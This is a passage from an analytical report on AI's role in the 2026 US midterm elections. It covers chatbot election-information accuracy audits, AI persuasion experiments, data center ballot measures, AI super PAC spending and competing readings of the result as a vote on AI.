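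The biggest gap is between chatbots and search summaries. A voter who types "where do I vote" into Google and reads the AI summary above the links has received election information from AI without using a chatbot, and could truthfully answer no to Pew's October question. But the 77 percent figure covers searches on every subject, so it doesn't measure election use either. The share of voters who got election information from AI in some form is probably well above 8 percent, but none of these surveys measures it.

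*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76 percent of people who use chatbots for this purpose sought candidates' positions, 71 percent checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40 percent looked for information on registration, polling places or voting by mail. The same share, about 3 percent of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. The percentages for election users have a margin of error of nearly six points because the survey included only 427 of them.

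Jonathan Nagler, who co-directs the NYU center, studied what people typed instead of relying on their memories, using queries to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and WildChat, a collection of conversations donated by ChatGPT users. Between 5 and 18 percent of the queries in his datasets were political, and people asked for facts, such as the election date, much more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for.

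Bode and Groome call this consistent with Pew's 8 percent, but Nagler counted queries and Pew counted people. A person who asked fifty political questions would add fifty to Nagler's total and one to Pew's. Neither dataset is a sample of American voters, and researchers first released WildChat in 2024, so many of its conversations can't be about the midterms. Pew also found that as many people sought help choosing a candidate as looked up how to vote, which is in slight tension with Nagler's second finding. The two findings can both be true if people ask for advice once and for facts many times.

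Some conversations are hard to put in either category. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Its answers were all factual in form, but he was using them to make up his mind.

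### How accurate were the answers?

Kevin Greene, a research manager at Princeton University, tested chatbots and Google's search summaries on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Some models gave no answer. Bode and Groome report that about 92 to 95 percent of the answers he got were accurate. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, and the language of the question also affected whether Google displayed a summary. Bode and Groome don't name the model versions.

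De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) reported much worse results in a second audit, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. They tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization that studies disinformation. In mid-June they asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading ones for each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. They compared the answers to the ordinary questions with a reference they had compiled from official sources. Only 71 percent of those answers in English and 55 percent in Spanish were both accurate and complete.

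| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

(The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Sonnet come from subtracting the drops that the researchers report.)

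Each model answered only 150 ordinary questions in English, once each, so a score in the sixties has a margin of error of about eight points. The bottom four models are effectively tied, but the gap between them and the top two is too large to be due to chance. The researchers reached five of the models through the interface for developers, and a voter using the consumer app might see different answers. They collected Meta's answers by hand, which makes that comparison even less reliable.

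Greenwood (2026) wrote in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* that 55 percent of the Spanish answers were inaccurate or incomplete. In fact, 55 percent passed and 45 percent failed.

The gap between 71 percent and Greene's 92 to 95 percent comes mostly from the grading standard. More than half of the 29 percent of English answers that fell short were correct but incomplete. Outdated and inaccurate answers together made up 12 percent of all English answers, fairly close to Greene's 5 to 8 percent. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and they warn that the results don't estimate nationwide performance.

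It is less clear how much the omissions matter. De la Fuente and colleagues count only the 12 percent as answers that could meaningfully mislead a voter. Yet their coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip to the polls. By that definition, all of the 29 percent could lead to someone losing their vote.

A newer and far larger audit came out in late October. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe 151,872 answers that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search products gave about 63 closely contested races. According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's reporting on the study, 13.9 percent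 of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9 percent of answers, the errors could mislead a voter, for example about the day of the election.

According to Bot Mutiny, about a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, a mistake voters can't fix afterward. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

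In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on tests by the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Of the answers about elections, 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 percent contained at least one factual error. An answer could fail for a partisan lean, or for citing a foreign state outlet, even if every fact in it was correct. A newsletter article by one of Forum AI's own experts, *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, misstated the 90 percent result as "The tools are wrong 90% of the time."

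| Audit | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Greene | Inaccurate answer on voting logistics or eligibility | 5–8% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June | Outdated or inaccurate answer, in English | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October | Outdated or inaccurate answer on voting logistics | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June | Any of the above, or incomplete | 29% |
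| Forum AI, May | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | nearly 36% |

Chatbots have probably improved since the last national election. In 2024 the newsroom Proof News and academic partners tested five models, and *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that more than 60 percent of the answers from Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral were inaccurate. The comparison is rough because the questions and graders differed. Chatbots have remained weaker in Spanish. In Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, 52 percent of Spanish answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 43 percent of English answers to the same 25 questions.

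### What an error rate means for one voter

A 5 percent error rate sounds low, but a voter may need to know the registration deadline, the polling place, its hours, which ID to bring and how to return a mail ballot. If e is the share of wrong answers and a voter asks n questions, the chance of getting at least one wrong answer is

P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate | 1 question | 3 questions | 5 questions | 10 questions |
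|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 8% | 8% | 22% | 34% | 57% |
| 13.9% | 14% | 36% | 53% | 78% |

So at Greene's rates, between a quarter and a third of voters who ask five questions would get something wrong.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a wrong answer to one question almost certainly makes a wrong answer to the next more likely. The October audit found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and most people probably ask the same chatbot all their questions. At an error rate of one in ten, five questions produce at least one wrong answer 41 percent of the time; at one in three, 87 percent. Errors should cluster further by language and around recent changes in state law.

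At the same average error rate, if errors cluster among certain voters, fewer voters get a wrong answer, but those who do get more of them. In the extreme case, where some voters get only wrong answers and everyone else gets none, the chance of getting at least one wrong answer stays at 5 to 8 percent however many questions a voter asks. The true figure for five questions lies between that range and the figure in the table.

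An error harms a voter only if it matters and the voter acts on it. With 5.9 percent of answers potentially misleading, a voter who asks five questions has a 26 percent chance of getting at least one such answer, again assuming independence. A voter who checks the crucial deadline on the state's website avoids most of the danger. None of the audits followed actual voters, so nobody knows how many missed a deadline or went to the wrong place because of a chatbot.

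### Old conspiracy theories and new fakes

Chatbots do better with familiar falsehoods. Mark Krass, a postdoctoral fellow at the Brennan Center, tested Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar on three tasks: answering questions built on election conspiracy theories, identifying deepfakes, and responding to requests for deceptive images, such as a dumpster full of ballots. The team ran the study between February and August, according to Krass's colleague Ahmed (2026) in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. The chatbots consistently contradicted the conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

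On conspiracy theories, newer models don't seem to behave differently from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. De la Fuente and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and other 2026 models leading questions, and the models refuted the false premise in 91 percent of their English answers and 89 percent of their Spanish ones. Only 1 or 2 percent of the answers endorsed it, and most of the rest were noncommittal.

In October, the Brennan Center reran the spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company, according to Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*. Chatbots were also still bad at recognizing AI-generated images. California now requires these images to carry digital labels, but most chatbots don't check for them, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*.

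A case from Texas shows why chatbots that reject old falsehoods may still repeat new ones. On October 20, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared online and falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. Any model can draw on years of work by journalists and officials debunking claims of rigged voting machines, but no such record exists for a day-old accusation. Researchers call a topic with so little reliable information a data void. An audit that tests only well-known conspiracy theories will therefore overstate how safe chatbots are in the last two weeks of a campaign.

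### Can a conversation change a vote?

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for campaign ads. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points toward that candidate.

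The same month, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* in Science, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The same techniques made the models less accurate. The experiment measured opinions on issues, not votes.

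In both experiments, the researchers told the model to persuade. ChatGPT normally has no such instruction, and OpenAI says it monitors the model to keep its answers politically neutral. The experiments more closely resemble a chatbot run by a campaign. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that such chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse.

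The evidence is less worrying when people use chatbots to look things up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people who researched political issues with chatbots gained about as much knowledge as people who used search engines. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University worries about a subtler effect. He told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces a voter's existing views. The voter would then become more confident without learning much. An experiment in which a model argues against the voter's views can't detect this effect.

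A rough upper estimate for 2026 can be made by assuming that all of the 8 percent of adults who used chatbots for election information talked to one that favored the same candidate, and that each point on the preference scale raises the chance of voting for that candidate by one percentage point. An effect of 3.9 points would then add 0.08 × 3.9, or about 0.3 percentage points, to the candidate's share of the vote. The 10-point effect from Canada and Poland would add 0.8 points.

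These assumptions mostly overstate the effect. The 3.9 points applied only to the other side's supporters, ordinary chatbots don't all favor the same side, and chatbot users are younger than the average voter. Pew found that 11 percent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4 percent of older adults. Even if the effect were as large as 0.3 points, it would be small compared with the 8.6 points that Republican judicial candidates lost across North Carolina. It would not have changed the result for Michael Lee, who lost by 2.6 points, though it could decide a very close race.

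That fits *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), which argues that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on election outcomes. Its argument is likely to weaken as use grows. The share of adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9 to 15 percent in a year. Search summaries already reach most adults, but neither experiment tested them, and reading a paragraph above a list of links is very different from arguing with a chatbot for ten minutes.

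Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned experiment that should come closer to ordinary use. It would test VoteMate, a nonpartisan assistant that uses local election data to answer questions about a voter's actual ballot. The researchers want to find out whether VoteMate helps people make informed decisions and how it compares with general-purpose chatbots on accuracy and neutrality.

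### What election officials need

Bode and Groome's first takeaway is about election officials, who worry most about inaccurate AI content on elections and its effect on public trust, according to survey data presented by Lia Merivaki of Washington State University. Officials can't control what chatbots tell voters in their county, but they may have to deal with the results, such as voters who turn up on the wrong day.

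Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, described a wide communication gap between AI companies and election offices. Some officials have no access to tools that could help them, such as by drafting material for their jurisdiction, and others have access but lack the time or skills to use them. Linzer thinks civil society groups could help close the gap. Merivaki advised state and local governments to write their own rules, since no federal law governs AI in elections.

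Officials also have some influence over chatbots already. De la Fuente and colleagues found that answers to ordinary voter questions cited mostly government sources, and they advise election offices to keep their pages current and readable by the software that collects material for AI models. This is cheap and worth doing, but it probably won't be enough. The same audit found no clear relationship between a model's sources and its accuracy, and a model can cite the right page but omit the condition that matters. Developers would have to fix those omissions and the gap between English and Spanish.

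### AI and opinion polls

Bode and Groome think AI could transform how researchers measure public opinion. The appeal is clear from the response rate of Pew's October survey, which was 3 percent counting everyone who declined to join its panel or dropped out. Some researchers have tried asking a language model to answer as a person of a given age, region and party would, which costs almost nothing. But a simulated respondent can reflect only the model's training data and instructions, and a campaign poll is meant to detect recent changes.

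AI can also corrupt ordinary polls. In late 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College built a program that filled in online surveys as if it were a person, and it passed 99.8 percent of the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to flip the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 election. Pew selects its panel members at random, so a bot can't simply sign up. Surveys that let anyone volunteer are more exposed, including many of the cheap online polls that people cite in arguments about what voters think of AI.

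## Whether the result was a vote against AI

In the same Gizmodo article, Wright also concluded that the Democratic sweep was a nationwide rebuttal of the AI industry and of the view that it should go unregulated. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, similarly wrote in the Intercept that voters "fought back against tech oligarchs." Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, made a version of this argument from the right. He wrote that his party had "lost ground on AI safety" and proposed legislation to win the issue back by 2028 (Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*).

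Wright's conclusion is a mandate claim, an inference that because a side won, voters endorsed its position on a particular issue. It requires that voters knew roughly where the parties stood on AI, that they cared, and that enough of them voted on it to matter. Spicer's version requires less, because Republicans could have lost the argument about AI even if they lost the election over grocery prices.

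### Did voters know where the parties stood?

The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, searched for campaign messages about those companies in the captions of broadcast ads and the ad libraries of Meta and Google for July through October. The group's *The AI Election* (2026), finished just before the vote, counts 136 races for Congress and governor with "tech accountability" messages in paid media. Democratic campaigns ran them in 125 races and Republican campaigns in 28, so both parties must have run them in about 17.

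Democratic messages attacking Republicans over data centers or tech money appeared in every toss-up race for governor, in 86 percent of Senate toss-ups and in 74 percent of the House districts on the party's main list of seats to flip.

That falls short of knowing the parties' positions on AI. The group's listed search terms include "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online," but not "artificial intelligence," so an ad about children's safety on social media could count. The most common theme was that Big Tech and data centers raise the cost of living or corrupt Washington. Spending was also modest: Tech Oversight cites estimates of about $60 million, roughly 0.5 percent of AdImpact's final figure for all ad spending and a third of what sponsors spent on AI-generated ads.

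Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to air them, so 125 campaigns are unlikely to have chosen an ineffective one. This is decent evidence that the message polled well over the summer. But the group wrote before any votes came in, and called it only "potentially" a winning message. The later victories don't show that the message won votes, because any message that Democrats used widely in 2026 would have appeared mostly in winning campaigns. Similarly, Republican losses don't show that AI ads failed.

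The parties' positions on data centers also overlapped. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott while promising a moratorium on new data centers. But on September 21 Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and then won a state Senate race in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

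Trump's position was easier to identify. In September, Sargent (2026) described in *Trump's Angry Tirades on AI Accidentally Wreck GOP's Midterm Strategy* how the president's remarks undercut Republican efforts to look concerned about AI. Many voters therefore probably had a rough impression that Trump liked data centers and Democrats didn't.

A poll publicized by the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). That advantage may partly reflect a general preference for Democrats rather than opposition to AI. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit poll preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration. Someone fed up with Republicans might say they trust Democrats more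 on data centers without knowing what either party had proposed.

### How much did voters care?

The surveys seem to contradict each other on the second premise. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares several of them, including a TrueDot poll that OpenAI paid for. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports NBC's October poll.

| Survey | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
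| TrueDot, late October | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, other half of the sample | Data centers influenced their vote (after a yes-or-no question) | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | about 25% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were "crucial" | 23% |
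| NBC, October | AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot, late October | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |

The two TrueDot figures near the top of the table come from an experiment on question wording. The pollster split 1,952 registered voters at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Adding the yes-or-no question cut the share shown in the table from 57 to 33 percent. With nearly a thousand people in each half, sampling error could account for only a few points of the difference.

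NBC's 56 percent probably has the same weakness, because voters could call every issue on the list a major factor. In the same exit poll, 90 percent called government corruption a major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. With the 56 percent for AI and data centers, these shares add up to 382 percent, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues major factors.

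The 3 percent figures, by contrast, understate AI's influence, since people can vote partly on an issue that isn't their top one. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but NBC independently got the same result. A pre-election Pew ranking reportedly placed AI higher, at 11th of 16 issues, but still not near the top.

Christian Britschgi argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that data centers mattered more than their low ranking suggests. Hardly anyone would have named them as their top issue in 2024, he says, so 3 percent is a steep rise. He adds that voters mainly fear that data centers raise electricity prices, so some of the people who named the cost of living may have had data centers in mind. Both points are fair, but the second supports the claim that data centers mattered while weakening the claim that AI did, because a voter who is angry about a power bill has expressed no view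 on how the government should regulate AI models.

### Did it change votes?

Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Time, 2026) concluded that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. The exit polls show a correlation consistent with that conclusion. Most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Lundry reports that 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans were opposed.

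This correlation would exist even if nobody had voted on the issue. Suppose that 35 percent of voters were Democrats, 35 percent Republicans and 30 percent independents, and that 95 percent of Democrats, 60 percent of independents and 5 percent of Republicans voted for the Democratic candidate, whatever they thought of data centers. That candidate would then win 58 percent of the voters who opposed a local data center and 37 percent of everyone else. The 21-point gap would exist entirely because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers.

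The Republican figure is more informative. More than three in five Republicans opposed having a data center nearby, but CBS notes that Republicans still voted predominantly for their party's candidates. Most of those opponents did not switch parties over the issue. It could still have swayed some independents or kept some Republicans at home, and a few points can decide a close race.

Ohio's Senate race is the most plausible example of a vote against AI. Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. Lundry cites an August memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee that reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck. The memo predates the election, so it can't be a rationalization of the result. But Brown was also well known, had held Ohio's other Senate seat until 2024, and was running in a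 far better year for Democrats.

Britschgi reports that Democrats who led with data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, which goes against the mandate claim. Britschgi suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centers, leaving Democrats less to attack. A simpler explanation may be that, by Tech Oversight's count, these messages were most common in battlegrounds, where Democrats normally do worse than in safe seats.

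Republicans also lost ground in races where hardly anyone could have been voting on the candidates' views of AI, such as North Carolina's judicial contests.

### The local ballot questions

Voters in some places decided on data centers directly. Lundry tracked 47 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. It received 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes.

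| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit, mostly 25 megawatts | 14 | 71% |
| Process rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
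| Conditions on a data center seeking a tax break (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |

Other counts differ. Stanciuc, using figures from Ballotpedia and CNBC, reports that the restricting side won 40 of 41, while Britschgi reports that it lost two of the 41. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states instead of ten. Some of these differences may come from how people count several questions on one ballot, or measures that never mention data centers. All agree that the restricting side won nearly everywhere.

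The measures ranged from symbolic to binding. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn four rezonings covering roughly 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Alhambra, a California city of 80,000, was voting 83 percent in favor of locking in its ban, with some ballots still uncounted. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88 percent voted for restrictions. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

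Harwood, North Dakota, was the only exception in Lundry's count. About 75 percent of 430 voters there rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, zoning passed with just 53 percent of the vote, although it was the township's only way to get a say over a planned data center. According to Lundry, people vote against a data center they can picture but are much less sure about a procedure.

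The places that voted on data centers are not a random sample of the country. Wilmington held its votes because residents had gathered signatures against the rezonings, and towns without such opposition rarely vote on data centers. The 260,000 votes are also only about 0.2 percent of the turnout in a typical recent midterm. But national surveys also found widespread opposition, which makes local opposition to data centers among the best-established findings about this election. NBC and CBS both found 76 percent of voters opposed to a data center in their community, and the AP found about three-quarters. NBC and CBS have long shared their exit polling, so their figures are probably a single finding.

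### Why opposing a data center isn't a vote for AI regulation

The measures Lundry describes concerned land, zoning, electricity and who approves projects, and none concerned AI models. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026, for Fox Business) lists voters' concerns as electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility bills and pollution. A warehouse or a power plant could provoke most of the same objections.

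Opposition to data centers also depends heavily on distance. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. If the objection were mainly to AI, it shouldn't depend so much on where the data center is, because a chatbot works the same way wherever its servers are.

People and companies can also hold any combination of views on data centers and AI safeguards. Anthropic is a major backer of Public First, a political network that wants stronger safeguards, and is supposed to be the main customer of Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400-megawatt data center site in Texas. A homeowner might oppose the site and have no opinion on safety testing, or might want strict testing and welcome the construction jobs.

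Some evidence still supports the broader reading that people were voting against AI. When TrueDot asked people what worried them about data centers, 15 percent chose harms from AI, the same share as chose strain on the power grid and behind only electricity bills at 23 percent. Voters also have few other ways to vote against AI, so some may have used the zoning question to object to AI in general. And 28 percent told TrueDot that politicians who "aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than cited the data centers themselves.

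Polls about AI policy are better evidence of what people want from regulators than the election result is. Stanciuc mentions earlier polling in which voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of the AI race. Such polls suggest that tougher rules would be popular, but they don't show that anyone chose a member of Congress on that basis.

Limits on data center construction could slow AI development much more than a disclosure law would, even if the people who voted for them only wanted cheaper electricity. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centers have about 45 percent of planned US capacity.

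### What the AI super PACs spent

A second argument that the result was a vote against AI concerns the industry's political spending. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), which uses figures from the writer Molly White's tracker. That is about 2 percent of the $4.0 billion in independent spending on congressional races that PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026) compiled from federal filings.

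The money came from two opposing networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (preemption). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Anthropic supports the other network, Public First. In an NPR story on WYSU's site (2026), White compared the antagonism between the networks to the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

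The two networks clashed hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and who ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him, together nearly 30 percent of all AI super PAC money in the cycle. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who held much the same views. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centers. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors AI safety legislation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began and that the backlash had lifted him.

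In the general election, Leading the Future spent only about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline."

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." But Stan, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races, reports that most of the Republicans backed by either Leading the Future or Public First lost. A bad year for Republicans explains both sets of losses, while voters' desire for AI regulation would not easily explain why the Republicans backed by Public First lost.

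Headlines about the industry's losses also combined AI money with cryptocurrency money. Gil (2026), in *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*, reported that the two industries' super PACs had spent $112 million on the general election, $74.7 million of it on the losing side. Most of that was crypto money. Crypto committees spent $170.5 million of the two industries' $250 million total for the whole cycle (White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, charts $69.5 million of crypto spending on failed bets in competitive or uphill general election races. Subtracting that from Gil's $74.7 million leaves about $5 million for AI, roughly the amount of its spending on the South Carolina race. The subtraction is approximate because White's chart is nine days newer, but crypto clearly accounted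 for most of the losses.

### Why win rates mislead

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC network, said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White explains that a committee gets such a number by spending small sums on candidates who are going to win anyway, which also rewards friendly politicians. In White's own tally, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of 18 competitive ones.

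If s is the share of races with a sure winner and w is the win rate in the others, the overall win rate is

W = s + (1 − s) × w

Of Fairshake's 92 races, 74 were not competitive. It won all of those and 56 percent of the competitive ones, for an overall win rate of 91 percent. If it had lost every competitive race, it would still have reported a win rate of 80 percent. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

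Leading the Future prefers safe seats, so a high win rate isn't evidence of what voters think in its case either. Its money may still influence members of Congress, since even one with an easy race can be grateful for a donation or afraid of what the committee might do next time.

Even a count limited to competitive races does not separate voters' views of AI from their views of the parties. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Crypto committees, which supplied most of that money, had put $125.5 million behind Republicans and $45 million behind Democrats. Any donor that backed mostly Republicans in close races in 2026 would have lost most of them, even if voters liked its industry.

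Some Democrats tried to make the source of the money an issue. Tech Oversight found an ad in North Carolina's 1st District that attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout over her support from an AI super PAC. Such attacks make a backlash plausible in particular races, but nobody seems to have measured one.

### Prices and the president

The main rival explanation is that voters punished the president's party for high prices. In the AP's survey, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the economic issues that had helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party in 2026. The president's party usually does badly in midterms anyway.

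This explanation fits all three premises better. Voters knew who was president, nearly nine in ten called the cost of living a major or crucial factor, and Republicans lost ground in every kind of contest, including those for school boards and courts. It also explains much of the evidence about data centers. Lundry calls the midterms an affordability election in which data centers were the visible part, since voters cannot vote directly on grocery prices. Even Britschgi, who argues that this was a data center election, thinks it would be silly to credit a single issue for margins this large.

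Attributing the result to prices can also become a claim that voters endorsed a particular economic view. Lincicome (2026), in *Economic Populism Lost, Again*, writes that voters rejected the "price-hiking agenda" that both parties had promoted. Voters were clearly unhappy about prices, but it doesn't follow that they shared Lincicome's libertarian view of the cause. Many of the Democrats they elected had campaigned against big corporations.

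A candidate who makes a specific public promise and wins has a modest mandate to carry it out, even if the issue didn't decide the election. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all had tough stances on data centers in their platforms. Hinojosa can fairly say that Texans had heard about the moratorium when they elected her. A new member of Congress who wants to license AI models can say the same only if they campaigned on it.

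## The Cato Institute's three lessons and rival advice to the new Congress

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and advice for them began to appear within hours of the election result. Most of it concerns whether Congress can pass a federal AI law that Trump would sign, and what would then happen to existing state AI laws.

Three days after the vote, the Cato Institute published *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. In it, Jennifer Huddleston and Christopher Gardner (2026) call the midterms significant for AI policy in three ways: (1) the role AI played in the election, (2) the AI questions on the ballot and AI's part in voters' decisions, and (3) the results' effect on existing policy debates.

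As a libertarian institute, Cato starts from a presumption against new government powers. In September, Huddleston (2026) wrote in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that AI's risks can be balanced without shutting down innovation. People who share this view usually call their preferred approach light-touch regulation, meaning narrow rules aimed at demonstrated harms, with existing law used wherever possible.

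### The role AI played

The campaign provided considerable evidence for light-touch regulation. Known AI-generated ads made up less than 2 percent of ad spending, and nobody has shown that they changed votes. Alexander (2026), in *The United States midterms come for AI*, observed that AI mattered mainly as an issue on which candidates took positions, and much less through deepfakes or floods of disturbing content. If rules should respond to demonstrated harms, this is weak support for a broad new law. Existing law has also worked at least once, when the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the fake Biden call in 2024 without needing an AI statute.

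But harms are easiest to show where somebody has looked for them, and no study followed voters who saw a deepfake of Talarico or got a wrong registration deadline from a chatbot. The fine for the Biden call came after the New Hampshire primary. A regulator who waits for proof can often compensate victims later, but can't give back a vote to someone who missed the election. So anyone who wants the law to track shown harms has good reason to want them measured, for instance with regular chatbot audits before each election.

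### Ballot questions and voters' decisions

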